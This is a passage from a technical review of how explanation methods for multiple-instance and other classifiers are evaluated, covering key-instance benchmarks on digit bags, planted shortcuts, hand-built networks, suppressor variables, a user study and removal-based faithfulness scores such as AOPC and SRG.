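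A random ranking's AUPRC-2 score is roughly the proportion of instances in the target group, so the same score can be good on one task and mediocre on another.

### Three tasks with known evidence

Hense and colleagues applied AUPRC-2 to three tasks with bags of handwritten digits, each with its own rule for what counts as evidence:

- *4-Bags* has the same four classes as 4-MNIST-Bags and the same rule for which digits support and refute each class.
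- In *Pos-Neg*, the digits 4, 6 and 8 are positive and 5, 7 and 9 are negative. A bag belongs to class 1 if it contains more different positive digits than different negative ones, and to class 0 otherwise. Every positive digit supports class 1 and refutes class 0, every negative digit does the opposite, and the digits 0 to 3 are neutral.
- In *Adjacent Pairs*, a bag belongs to class 1 if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as 2 and 3. A digit in that range supports class 1 and refutes class 0 if one of its neighbours is in the bag. Otherwise it is neutral, as are the digits 5 to 9.

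To make each bag, they included each of the ten digits with probability one half, then drew 30 images of those digits. A typical bag has about five different digits, each appearing about six times. They trained each type of classifier 30 times on 2,000 bags and tested it on 1,000.

The table gives the average AUPRC-2 for the attention model, followed by the transformer. The last row is the AUC of the bag predictions.

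| Explanation | 4-Bags | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Single | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| AUC of the classifier | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.92 |

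Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network's layers, had the best score in five of the six cases. Integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input as the bag changes from all zeros to its real values, scored higher in the sixth. Both methods need access to the network's internals. Single, which doesn't need that access, scored within 0.05 of relevance propagation in every case.

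Single did best on Pos-Neg, where a digit means the same thing in every bag, and worst on Adjacent Pairs, where a 3 matters only if the bag also contains a 2 or a 4. Averaged over the attention models, it achieved about 81% of the possible improvement over the random baseline on 4-Bags and Pos-Neg but only 41% on Adjacent Pairs. Relevance propagation achieved 50% on that task.

Surprisingly, Single beat a random ranking on Adjacent Pairs. No digit forms a pair by itself, so an ideal classifier would put every one-digit bag in class 0, leaving Single no basis for ranking the digits. But a trained classifier may give a lone 2 a higher output than a lone 7 because 2s are more common in positive bags. Single can then separate digits that often form pairs from digits that never do, without detecting whether a pair is present.

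Hense and colleagues ruled out the other methods that alter the bag because these need too much computation for slides. They did not test them on the digits either, although 30 instances would have been few enough, so there are no results for MILLI or KernelSHAP on Pos-Neg or Adjacent Pairs. One Removed would probably have done badly, since each key digit typically has several copies. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) still includes Pos-Neg and Adjacent Pairs among its benchmarks for classifying bags.

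### Training attention to show evidence

*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) used 4-Bags and Adjacent Pairs to test a classifier whose attention is meant to serve as an explanation. During training, the classifier has two attention branches. The main branch learns to predict the correct class. The second learns to change the prediction while keeping its attention close to the main branch's, so it has to find the instances where a small shift of attention changes the prediction a lot. The main branch's attention then ranks the supporting instances, and the second branch's ranks the refuting ones.

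They compared this model, CAR-MIL, with a standard attention model, which they explained by its attention weights and by Single. The table gives averages over ten trainings:

| Model and explanation | Adjacent Pairs, supporting half | Adjacent Pairs, AUPRC-2 | 4-Bags, supporting half | 4-Bags, AUPRC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, random ranking | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.306 | 0.312 |
| Standard model, attention | 0.769 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.531 |
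| Standard model, Single | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| CAR-MIL, attention | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.897 |

Ordinary attention does so badly on AUPRC-2 because it ranks refuting digits poorly. On 4-Bags, its separate score for supporting digits is about the same as Single's. AUPRC-2 averages the supporting and refuting scores, so attention's refuting score must be about 0.19, which is worse than a random ranking. Attention gives high weights to both supporting and refuting digits, so reversing its order puts the refuting digits near the bottom.

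Chraki and colleagues state that CAR-MIL has the highest scores on both tasks. Their results support this for AUPRC-2, but Single scored slightly higher on the supporting half of 4-Bags (0.879 against 0.868).

The comparison also changes both the classifier and the explanation. Single explains the standard model, which had a bag AUC of 0.857 on Adjacent Pairs, while CAR-MIL's attention explains CAR-MIL, which had a bag AUC of 0.941. Whatever the explanation method, explanations of a classifier that has learned the rule better will tend to match the rule better. Applying Single to CAR-MIL would help separate the two effects, but Chraki and colleagues do not report this. On 4-Bags, where both models have an AUC above 0.99, CAR-MIL's lead over Single is only 0.02. The result is also of limited use to someone who has to explain an existing classifier, because CAR-MIL requires training a new one.

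### A bad explanation or a bad model

These scores measure faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the labelled key instances. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore calls such a score plausibility, and describes it as a comparison with the concept that an accurate model is expected to have learned. *BAGEL* also warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth.

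Accuracy supports that expectation more strongly for some datasets than for others. If the other digits in a bag are unrelated to its label, only the 8s and 9s contain information about it, and a classifier that labels 97% of new bags correctly must be using them. But it may not use every 8 and 9. In one example from Early and colleagues, a partly obscured 8 received a weaker attribution than the other 8s in the bag. That digit is still labelled an 8, so a method that ranked it below an irrelevant digit would score lower, even if the classifier had failed to recognise it.

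The inference is much weaker for photographs and tissue. The classifiers for SIVAL and the colon images misclassified about one bag in five, and a background can contain clues that correlate with the label. For photographs of a cola can, MILLI highlighted red areas in the background as well as the can. Early and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the classifier relies heavily on the colour red. If they are right, MILLI received a lower score for correctly showing what the classifier uses. The labels for the colon images are also incomplete, and the test skips unlabelled patches, so it cannot check an explanation that highlights them.

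In MIL more generally, accurate bag predictions also do not guarantee accurate instance predictions. Vanwinckelen, Tragante do O and colleagues (2016) found a large difference in practice between bag and instance accuracy. According to Carbonneau and colleagues, the best classifier of bags is rarely the best classifier of instances.

Lymph-node slides from CAMELYON16 provide a striking example, since pathologists have outlined the tumours in them. Chraki and colleagues measured how well each model's attention ranked the tumour patches:

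| Model | AUC on slides | AUPRC on tumour patches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention model | 0.987 | 0.932 |
| CAR-MIL | 0.999 | 0.948 |
| DSMIL | 0.989 | 0.806 |
| TransMIL (transformer) | 0.999 | 0.282 |

TransMIL classifies the slides almost perfectly, yet its attention ranks the tumour patches far worse than the other models' attention does. Attention may be a poor explanation of this model, because a transformer passes information between patches before it pools them, and a patch with a high weight may hold information from a tumour elsewhere. Alternatively, TransMIL may really rely on tissue outside the tumour. The labels are not enough to determine which is true.

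Comparing several methods on the same trained model removes some of this ambiguity, because all of them are then explaining the same model. Early and colleagues and Hense and colleagues mostly compare methods this way. If two methods rank the instances very differently, at least one of them misrepresents the model. But the method with the higher score is more faithful only if the model follows the labelled rule. If a classifier instead detects ink marks on cancerous slides, a heatmap of the tumour would score higher than a heatmap of the ink, even though the ink is what the classifier uses.

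The scores on 4-Bags are better evidence about the explanation methods than those on Adjacent Pairs, because the 4-Bags classifiers had learned to separate the classes, with an AUC of 1.00. On Adjacent Pairs, the AUC was 0.88 for the attention model and 0.92 for the transformer, and both Single and relevance propagation scored higher on the transformer. Their imperfect scores may partly reflect what the classifiers failed to learn.

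### Other defensible evidence rules

Even if a classifier follows the labelling rule exactly, someone has to decide which instances count as evidence. For example, a bag in 4-Bags might contain one 8, no 9 and 28 other digits. Under the evidence rule, the 8 supports class 3 because class 3 requires an 8. But no coalition of this bag's instances contains a 9, so an ideal classifier outputs 0 for class 3 on all of them. The exact Shapley value of the 8 for class 3 is therefore 0, the same as for an irrelevant digit. The 8 also counts as evidence against class 2 under the rule, but its Shapley value for class 2 is 0 as well.

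Both answers are reasonable. The evidence rule describes what an 8 does across all possible bags, while the Shapley value describes what it does in this one. The choice has a large effect on the scores. Exact Shapley values for an ideal classifier would get an NDCG@n of only about 0.74 to 0.8 on 4-MNIST-Bags, depending on how one averages over bags and classes, and again leaving out cases without a supporting digit. MILLI scored 0.942, so the trained classifiers must have raised their output for class 3 slightly in response to an 8, even without a 9 in the bag, and MILLI must have detected this. A classifier with sharper outputs could follow the labels more closely and still have explanations that score worse.

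The evidence rules also differ from task to task. In Adjacent Pairs, a 3 is neutral unless a 2 or a 4 is in the bag. By the same logic, an 8 in 4-Bags should be neutral for class 3 unless a 9 is in the bag. The treatment of negative bags varies too. No digit supports class 0 in 4-MNIST-Bags, because the class depends only on what is missing. Colon images are also negative because of what they lack, epithelial cells, but Early and colleagues count patches with inflammatory cells and fibroblasts as support for the negative class.

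Redundant evidence can also make a correct explanation score badly. In a bag with six 8s, the labels mark all six as key, although any one of them would give the bag the same label. An explanation that credits only one 8 loses most of its points, even if the classifier takes a maximum and its output comes from that 8 alone. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), citing 2021 work by Faber and colleagues, describes the same pitfall for graphs, where comparing a method with only one of several correct explanations can make the method look worse than it is.

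*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examines a standard test for graph explanations in which the official answer is a house-shaped group of five nodes. For several types of node, the square or the triangle within the house led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. The paper recommends searching for the smallest pattern that produces a given network's prediction and using that as the correct answer. For a bag with six 8s, this search would return a single 8, and a fair test would have to accept any of the six.

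## Tests on models whose reliance is known

A test against labelled key instances does not show whether the classifier uses those instances. Researchers can remove this doubt by testing explanation methods on models whose reliance they already know. Some write the model by hand. Others plant a shortcut in the training data and check that the model has learned it, or generate data in which they can change an input cleanly and measure the model's response. The studies below use tables, texts, images and time series instead of bags, but several test LIME and SHAP.

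### Writing the model by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by setting the weights by hand instead of training the networks. Each network has one known behaviour, so the researchers could derive the correct attributions from its formula.

Their interaction unit pairs a number $x$ with a switch $c$, which is 0 or 1 and selects the weight that $x$ receives:

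$$M(x, c) = \begin{cases} w^{(1)}x & \text{if } c = 0 \\ w^{(2)}x & \text{if } c = 1 \end{cases}$$

To define the true attributions, Lee and colleagues set $x$ to zero first and $c$ second, and record how much the output changes each time:

$$\phi_x = M(x, c) - M(0, c), \qquad \phi_c = M(0, c) - M(0, 0)$$

If $w^{(1)} = 1$, $w^{(2)} = 3$, $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the output is 6. Setting $x$ to zero first removes all of it, so $x$ gets 6 and $c$ gets 0, even though the switch $c$ had tripled the output from 2 to 6. Switching $c$ off first would give 4 to $c$ and 2 to $x$. Shapley values average the two orders and give 4 to $x$ and 2 to $c$, so they fail this test because of a convention.

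The true attributions depend on the order in which the inputs are set to zero. In another unit, the switch cancels $x$ completely, which is the same formula with $w^{(2)} = 0$, but Lee and colleagues set $c$ to zero first. With $w^{(1)} = 1$, $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the true attributions are 2 for $x$ and −2 for $c$. The order used in the interaction unit would give both inputs 0.

The table gives the mean squared error of four methods on these units and on two others, a weighted sum and a logical OR. In the OR, the true inputs share the credit equally, just as two 8s do in a bag that needs only one.

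| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Cancellation | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.352 |

All four methods pass the test on the weighted sum. Integrated gradients assigns zero to both members of a cancelling pair, which would have been correct under the other convention. The reversal between the two middle columns is therefore weak evidence for or against either integrated gradients or Shapley values.

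KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the method that uses random orders, but its error is much larger on the cancellation and OR units. The difference must come from how it estimates the values, probably from using too few coalitions. OR is the rule behind the standard MIL assumption, so anyone applying KernelSHAP to bags should check that its estimates have converged.

Tests with known answers can also reveal software errors. DeepLIFT, a method that traces the output back through the network, had an error of 62.9 on a unit where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues found that Captum, a widely used software library, caused the error by applying a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero.

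### Planting a shortcut in the data

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied some of the texts, inserted artificial words that occur nowhere else into the copies, and labelled each copy according to those words. The copies made each collection 20% larger.

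The tests used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, one inserted word determines the label. In the second, that word determines the label only if another special word is also present. In the third, the order of two special words determines the label. The data also included ordinary texts with a single word from the two-word shortcuts inserted and the label unchanged, to stop the model from treating every text with a special word as artificial.

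Bastings and colleagues then checked that the trained models relied on the shortcut. On test texts labelled by the shortcut alone, these models all scored at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original texts scored 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the test texts predicted the label. The inserted words therefore decide the class. The other words could still shift the model's confidence slightly, but a faithful explanation should rank them lower.

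The table reports precision, which for a two-word shortcut is the share of those two words that are among the two highest-scoring words. It gives the range over the three collections for two models, the transformer BERT and an older recurrent network, the LSTM. It compares LIME, run with 3,000 altered texts per explanation, with scoring each word by the size of the output's gradient at that word.

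| Shortcut | LIME, BERT | LIME, LSTM | Gradient, BERT | Gradient, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Word that needs another word | 0.59–0.88 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Two words in order | 0.71–0.78 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.56 |

LIME found single words almost every time but often missed one word of a pair. The gradient did better than LIME on BERT but worse on most of the LSTM tests, so a method's success on one model doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

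LIME did worse on average when it deleted words than when it replaced them with a marker for unknown words. Deleting a word moves all the later words forward, which may disrupt a model that processes words in order but does not affect a bag classifier that ignores order.

A model might ignore a planted feature if the original data already predict the label well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) therefore reassigns labels so that the original features predict them less well and a model must use the planted one to be accurate. The paper also warns that a model may legitimately use the absence of a planted feature, so a fair test has to count every place where the feature could have appeared.

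### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

In planted-shortcut tests, the researcher knows where to look, but a user debugging a model usually doesn't know what is wrong with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class.

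Reliance was measured by adding the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. A model counted as reliant if more than 85% of the images moved to the signal's class. It counted as normal if, for every signal and class, fewer than 10% moved.

The gradient-based attributions could reveal a visible tag or stripe to someone who already suspected it, but they worked less well for the blurred background. On images without the signal, they did not reliably distinguish models that relied on it from normal ones. They also highlighted a tag that a normal model did not use. In a study with 200 people, none of the explanations helped participants who had not been told about the possible signals.

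These results do not cover LIME or KernelSHAP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation on this task, and gives a more optimistic assessment of whether some of them can detect unknown shortcuts.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a subtler signal than an artificial word. They placed one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but replacing the original name in a positive review with the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. In negative reviews, the "positive" actor's name lowered it from 70% to 33%.

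The model therefore relied on the names heavily but not completely, as a model trained on real data might. LIME distinguished the planted names from random ones about as well as a method by Eshuijs and colleagues that uses the model's internals, and better than integrated gradients did. However, LIME's scores for the two groups of names were closer together, so choosing a cut-off would be harder without knowing which names were planted. LIME also needed 3,000 runs of the model per explanation, while the internal method needed one.

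### Measuring the model's response

Researchers can also train a model normally and then measure what it relies on, provided they can change its inputs without creating artefacts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the model's ground truth from the data's and base their benchmark on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. Each bird has six parts, such as a beak and wings, and their combination determines its class. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a bird's wings does not create an unfamiliar input.

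Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a part as the fall in the model's output when they remove it. These values describe what the model does even when its prediction is wrong. One Removed would give the same values if the parts were instances in a bag, so the benchmark shares that method's weakness with redundant evidence.

They turned the birds into silhouettes, and then into time series by measuring the distance from the centre of each bird to successive points on its outline. For tables, they trained a network on three features between 0 and 1, with the label depending on whether

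$$0.5\sin\tfrac{\pi x_1}{2} + 0.25\sin\tfrac{\pi x_2}{2} + 0.125\sin\tfrac{\pi x_3}{2} > 0.6$$

The table shows how much the attributions overlap with the true importances, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Data | LIME | KernelSHAP | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.293 | 0.342 | 0.380 (DeepLIFT and integrated gradients) |
| Time series | 0.442 | 0.007 | 0.522 (RISE) |
| Table | 0.560 | 0.601 | 0.980 (gradient) |

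On the time series, KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature, and its scores were almost unrelated to the true ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it did not account for the dependence between neighbouring points, and that their small set of reference series may have made the scores worse. This failure is a reason for caution in applying KernelSHAP to tissue slides.

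On the silhouettes, the choice of measure reverses the ranking. LIME had the lowest overlap but the best score, 0.932, on a measure of whether important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones. KernelSHAP came second with 0.848, and the other methods scored between 0.50 and 0.57. LIME and KernelSHAP group similar pixels before scoring them, which separates the bird from the background, but they were poor at finding the parts of the bird that mattered.

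The gradient's near-perfect result in the table is largely due to how importance is defined there. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a feature by 0.01 rather than remove it, and the response to such a small change is almost the same as a gradient. LIME and KernelSHAP set the feature to zero, so they measure a different effect.

The two answers can conflict. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = x_3 = 0.7$, the sum in the formula is 0.83. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it to 0.33 and changes the class, while setting $x_2$ to zero leaves it just above 0.6. Yet lowering $x_2$ by 0.01 changes the sum about 29 times as much as lowering $x_1$ by 0.01, because $x_1$ is at the peak of the sine curve, where the curve is flat. A method that ranks $x_1$ first is therefore wrong by this benchmark, even though removing $x_1$ changes the sum more.

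*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) takes the true attributions from the formula that generated the labels instead of from the trained network. Each table has three classes and 20 features, five or six of which matter. Each class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. The scores are weighted sums in the linear task, while the sparse nonlinear task uses terms such as $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$ and the interaction task uses products such as $x_0x_1 + x_2$. A feature's true attribution is the size of the score's slope for that feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from its average.

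The rank correlation in the table measures how closely each method's ranking matches the true one. The noise share is the fraction of total attribution given to irrelevant features.

| Task | LIME, rank correlation | SHAP, rank correlation | LIME, noise share | SHAP, noise share | Noise share if all features scored equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.172 | 0.160 | 0.75 |
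| Sparse nonlinear | 0.358 | 0.511 | 0.619 | 0.409 | 0.75 |
| Interaction | 0.230 | 0.466 | 0.629 | 0.496 | 0.70 |

LIME does well when the rule is linear, like its surrogate model, and badly when features interact. On the interaction task, its noise share is barely better than if it had given every feature the same score. SHAP does better, but Katakam used a version that needs access to the network's internals, so the result does not apply to KernelSHAP. Katakam's own gradient-based method had the highest rank correlation on all three tasks, at 0.707, 0.516 and 0.534.

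A method may also score badly on the noise share for describing the network correctly. Katakam's network reached 100% accuracy on its training data even though added noise had made some of the labels wrong. It must have memorised those labels, and could have used the irrelevant features to do so. Katakam leaves out misclassified test cases for a similar reason, but a network can respond to irrelevant features and still predict the right class.

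### Inputs that only cancel noise

A model may have good reason to use an input that is unrelated to the label. Suppose that the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and that some noise $d$, independent of the label, is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. The model receives two inputs:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

$x_2$ alone contains no information about the label. $x_1$ alone determines the label when it is 3 or −3, but when it is 1 or −1, a model that uses only $x_1$ can do no better than chance, so it is right two thirds of the time overall. The linear model $f = x_1 - x_2$ uses both inputs and is always right. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a *suppressor variable*.

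When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the model correctly outputs −1. Replacing $x_2$ with its average of 0 changes the output to 1, so One Removed gives $x_2$ an attribution of −2. It gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1. Interventional Shapley values are the same here, so both methods give the score that is larger in magnitude to the input that is unrelated to the label. Observational Shapley values also give that input a nonzero score. Each input gets −0.5, because neither alone changes the expected output from 0 but together they determine it.

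*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) treats this as an error because it holds that an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adopts the same requirement as a tentative definition and warns that attributions to suppressors can lead people to misinterpret a model. The problem is widespread. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that gradient-based scores and layer-wise relevance propagation return the weights of a linear model, which here are 1 and −1.

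Others define importance as influence on the model, and by that definition the attribution to $x_2$ is correct, because the model uses $x_2$ and its prediction becomes wrong without it. Similarly, a slide classifier might judge how dark the tumour patches are after correcting for stain strength, which it estimates from healthy patches. The healthy patches would then get attributions although they contain no sign of disease. A pathologist looking for signs of disease would be misled, but the mistake would be to read an attribution as a claim about the tissue. An explanation that left out the healthy patches would also fail to show that the classifier fails on slides without them.

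### Whether the results apply to large models

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method may not perform in practice as it does on handwritten networks. They respond that only a handwritten model guarantees the intended behaviour, that their units imitate situations that occur in real applications, and that they also tested trained networks.

Their results support this reply better for some methods than for others. On networks trained to imitate the interaction unit, LIME's error was 0.104 and that of Shapley values from random orders was 0.074, almost the same as on the handwritten networks. For integrated gradients, the error on the cancellation unit fell from 0.175 on the handwritten network to 0.060 on the trained one. This difference is expected because gradients depend on how a network computes its output. A model-agnostic method depends only on the outputs, so its result applies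 to every model that computes the same function, whatever its size. It is still uncertain whether large trained models compute functions as simple as these.

Lee and colleagues also trained a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and measured the share of the attribution that went to that word. Removing one token at a time, as One Removed does, gave a share of 1.00, though a single trigger with no substitute is the ideal case for that method. Shapley values from random orders gave 0.67, LIME 0.37 and KernelSHAP 0.14.

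However, this training had damaged the model, which then solved only 8% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from about 50%. In a version that kept its general abilities, no method gave the trigger a share above 0.08. That version is closer to a model people would use, but Lee and colleagues had trained it to respond less strictly to the trigger, so the correct share is less clear.

Researchers can sometimes verify what a realistic model relies on without planting a feature for it to use. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks trained in 2021 to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same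 size, and the networks did worse on X-rays from other sources. This confirms that the networks used the markers, but it doesn't provide a complete list of what they used, which would be needed to score an explanation.

Tests on small models are better at exposing an explanation method's faults than at showing that it is reliable. If LIME misses one of two interacting words when nothing else predicts the label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler combinations on a slide. Finding both words would be much weaker evidence that it can handle those combinations.

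### Whether more correct explanations help people

All these tests assume that a more correct explanation is more useful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Each participant saw curves with a highlighted region and had to predict how a simulated AI would classify them. The AI assigned a curve to class A if it contained an added peak and to class B if it contained an added valley. Random bumps of similar size hid the added feature, so participants needed the highlighting to find it, but they still had to work out for themselves what to look for in the highlighted region.

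Baer and colleagues controlled correctness by shifting the highlighted region so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added feature. Each participant saw only one level. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the class of 20 more without it:

| Correctness of the highlighting | Average accuracy | Participants who said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
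| 85% | 62.5% | not given |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since true accuracy at 85% could be anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 2 points higher than at 100%. Gaps of this size between explanation methods may or may not matter to users.

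Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others stayed close to guessing. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe the rule. Some of the others may have learned to use the highlighting without understanding the AI, or may have found the rule hard to put into words.

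The simulated AI always followed the rule that generated the curves, so a correct explanation of the AI was also correct about the task. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to test whether people notice a model's flaw when they see an accurate explanation of it.

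## Measuring faithfulness by removing instances

A *removal test* requires neither labelled key instances nor prior knowledge of what the classifier relies on, which users explaining a real slide classifier usually lack. The user deletes instances from the bag in order of attribution, highest first, and runs the classifier after each deletion. If the attributions are faithful, the output for the chosen class should fall early.

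### From a curve to a score

Plotting the output against the number of deleted instances gives a *perturbation curve*. Early and colleagues summarise it with AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, which other researchers had designed for images. Let $X^{(i)}$ be the bag without the $i$ instances that have the highest attributions. Then

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\big[F_c(X) - F_c(X^{(i)})\big]$$

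The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the output over every step from the first deletion until one instance remains. Some researchers instead report the area under the curve, which averages the outputs themselves. A faithful ranking should have a large AOPC and a small area under the curve.

AOPC is hard to interpret by itself, because some predictions collapse quickly whatever the order of deletion. Early and colleagues therefore subtract the average AOPC of $r$ random orders $R_1, \dots, R_r$ from that of the order $O$ they are testing:

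$$\text{AOPC-R} = \text{AOPC}(O) - \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\text{AOPC}(R_j)$$

They used ten random orders. A score of zero means that the ranking did no better than chance.

*Patch flipping*, the version that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues developed for slides, compares the ranking with its own reverse. They sort the patches by attribution, divide them into 100 groups of equal size and delete one group at a time. They do this once with the most relevant patches first and once with the least relevant first. For each order they calculate the area under the curve, where $X^{(m)}$ is now the slide without the first $m$ groups:

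$$\text{AUPC} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100}F_c(X^{(m)})$$

The final score, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is the area between the two curves:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUPC}_{\text{least relevant first}} - \text{AUPC}_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

Both curves start with the full slide and end with no patches, so their end points cancel and the array of zeros that stands in for the empty slide doesn't affect the SRG. *DocXEval* (2026) uses a similar score outside pathology, to evaluate explanations of models that process documents. It computes AOPC for the descending, ascending and random orders and combines the results into one score.

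The measures differ greatly in how much computation they need. With ten random orders, AOPC-R takes $11(k-1) + 1$ calls to the classifier for one ranking. A bag of 30 digits needs 320 calls, the average colon image 2,894, and a slide with 10,000 patches about 110,000. Early and colleagues found AOPC-R infeasible for the colon images. They also left out the graph network on the digits, because each call to that network took four times as long as a call to the others. They did not try stopping after the first few deletions, which would have reduced the number of calls.

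Patch flipping takes about 200 calls regardless of slide size, but the test is coarser. On a slide with 10,000 patches, each group contains 100, so the order within the top 100 doesn't affect the score. If ten tumour patches decide the prediction, a ranking that puts them in places 1 to 10 scores the same as one that puts them in places 91 to 100.

Scores also vary between slides, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues compare methods slide by slide, by the size of the difference in scores and by rank. Ranks can separate methods whose scores hardly differ. In one of their examples, two methods had average ranks of 1.5 and 2.1 even though the difference between their scores was negligible.

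### Two good rankings with different scores

The table shows four orders of deleting instances from the earlier bag {8, 8, 9, 9, 3}, using an ideal classifier that outputs 1 for class 3 as long as the bag contains both an 8 and a 9. Random orders have an average AOPC of 0.45. The SRG here treats each digit as a group.

| Order of deletion | Output after each deletion | AOPC | AOPC-R | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
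| 8, 8, 9, 9, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 8, 9, 8, 9, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 8, 8, 3, 9, 9 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.2 |

Deleting both 8s first gives an AOPC of 0.75, while alternating 8s and 9s gives 0.50. Both orders rank the four key digits, which have equal Shapley values, ahead of the 3. The alternating order scores barely better than chance on AOPC-R.

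A high score does not require finding the key digits. The order 8, 8, 3, 9, 9 gets 0.75 even though it ranks the irrelevant 3 above both 9s. The order that starts with the 3 scores as high as the alternating one.

AOPC measures how soon deleting instances changes the prediction. For this bag, the quickest way to change it is to delete every copy of one digit, but the attributions of individual digits do not show which digits to delete together. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also reports the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class, which addresses this problem directly. Here, that change is the deletion of two identical digits.

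The four key digits have equal exact Shapley values, so the order in which they are deleted is random. The first two digits deleted are identical one time in three, which gives an average AOPC of 0.58. MILLI's sampling gave both 8s higher attributions than the 9s in this bag, so its AOPC is 0.75. MILLI would therefore score higher than exact Shapley values because of an arbitrary imbalance between equally important digits.

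The SRG corrects this, because it also deletes digits in the reverse order. With the order 8, 8, 9, 9, 3, the reverse deletes the 3 and both 9s first, and the two remaining 8s are not enough for class 3. With the alternating order, an 8 and a 9 remain after three deletions, and the output is still 1. The alternating order's gain on this curve equals its loss on the other, so both orders score 0.2. The SRG also gives lower scores to the two orders that rank the 3 above both 9s. It does not detect every mistake, since 8, 8, 9, 3, 9 also scores 0.2.

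### The conflict in the 2022 results

On 4-MNIST-Bags, MILLI ranked the labelled key digits far better than its rivals did. Averaged over the classifiers, its NDCG@n was 0.942 and the next best was 0.833. On AOPC-R, however, MILLI tied at 0.186 with LIME using random coalitions and KernelSHAP using the highest-weight ones. The results for MI-Net, the classifier that pools embeddings, show the contrast:

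| Method | NDCG@n | AOPC-R |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.722 | 0.138 |
| One Removed | 0.811 | 0.187 |
| Combined | 0.775 | 0.184 |
| KernelSHAP, random coalitions | 0.813 | 0.186 |
| KernelSHAP, highest-weight coalitions | 0.773 | 0.187 |
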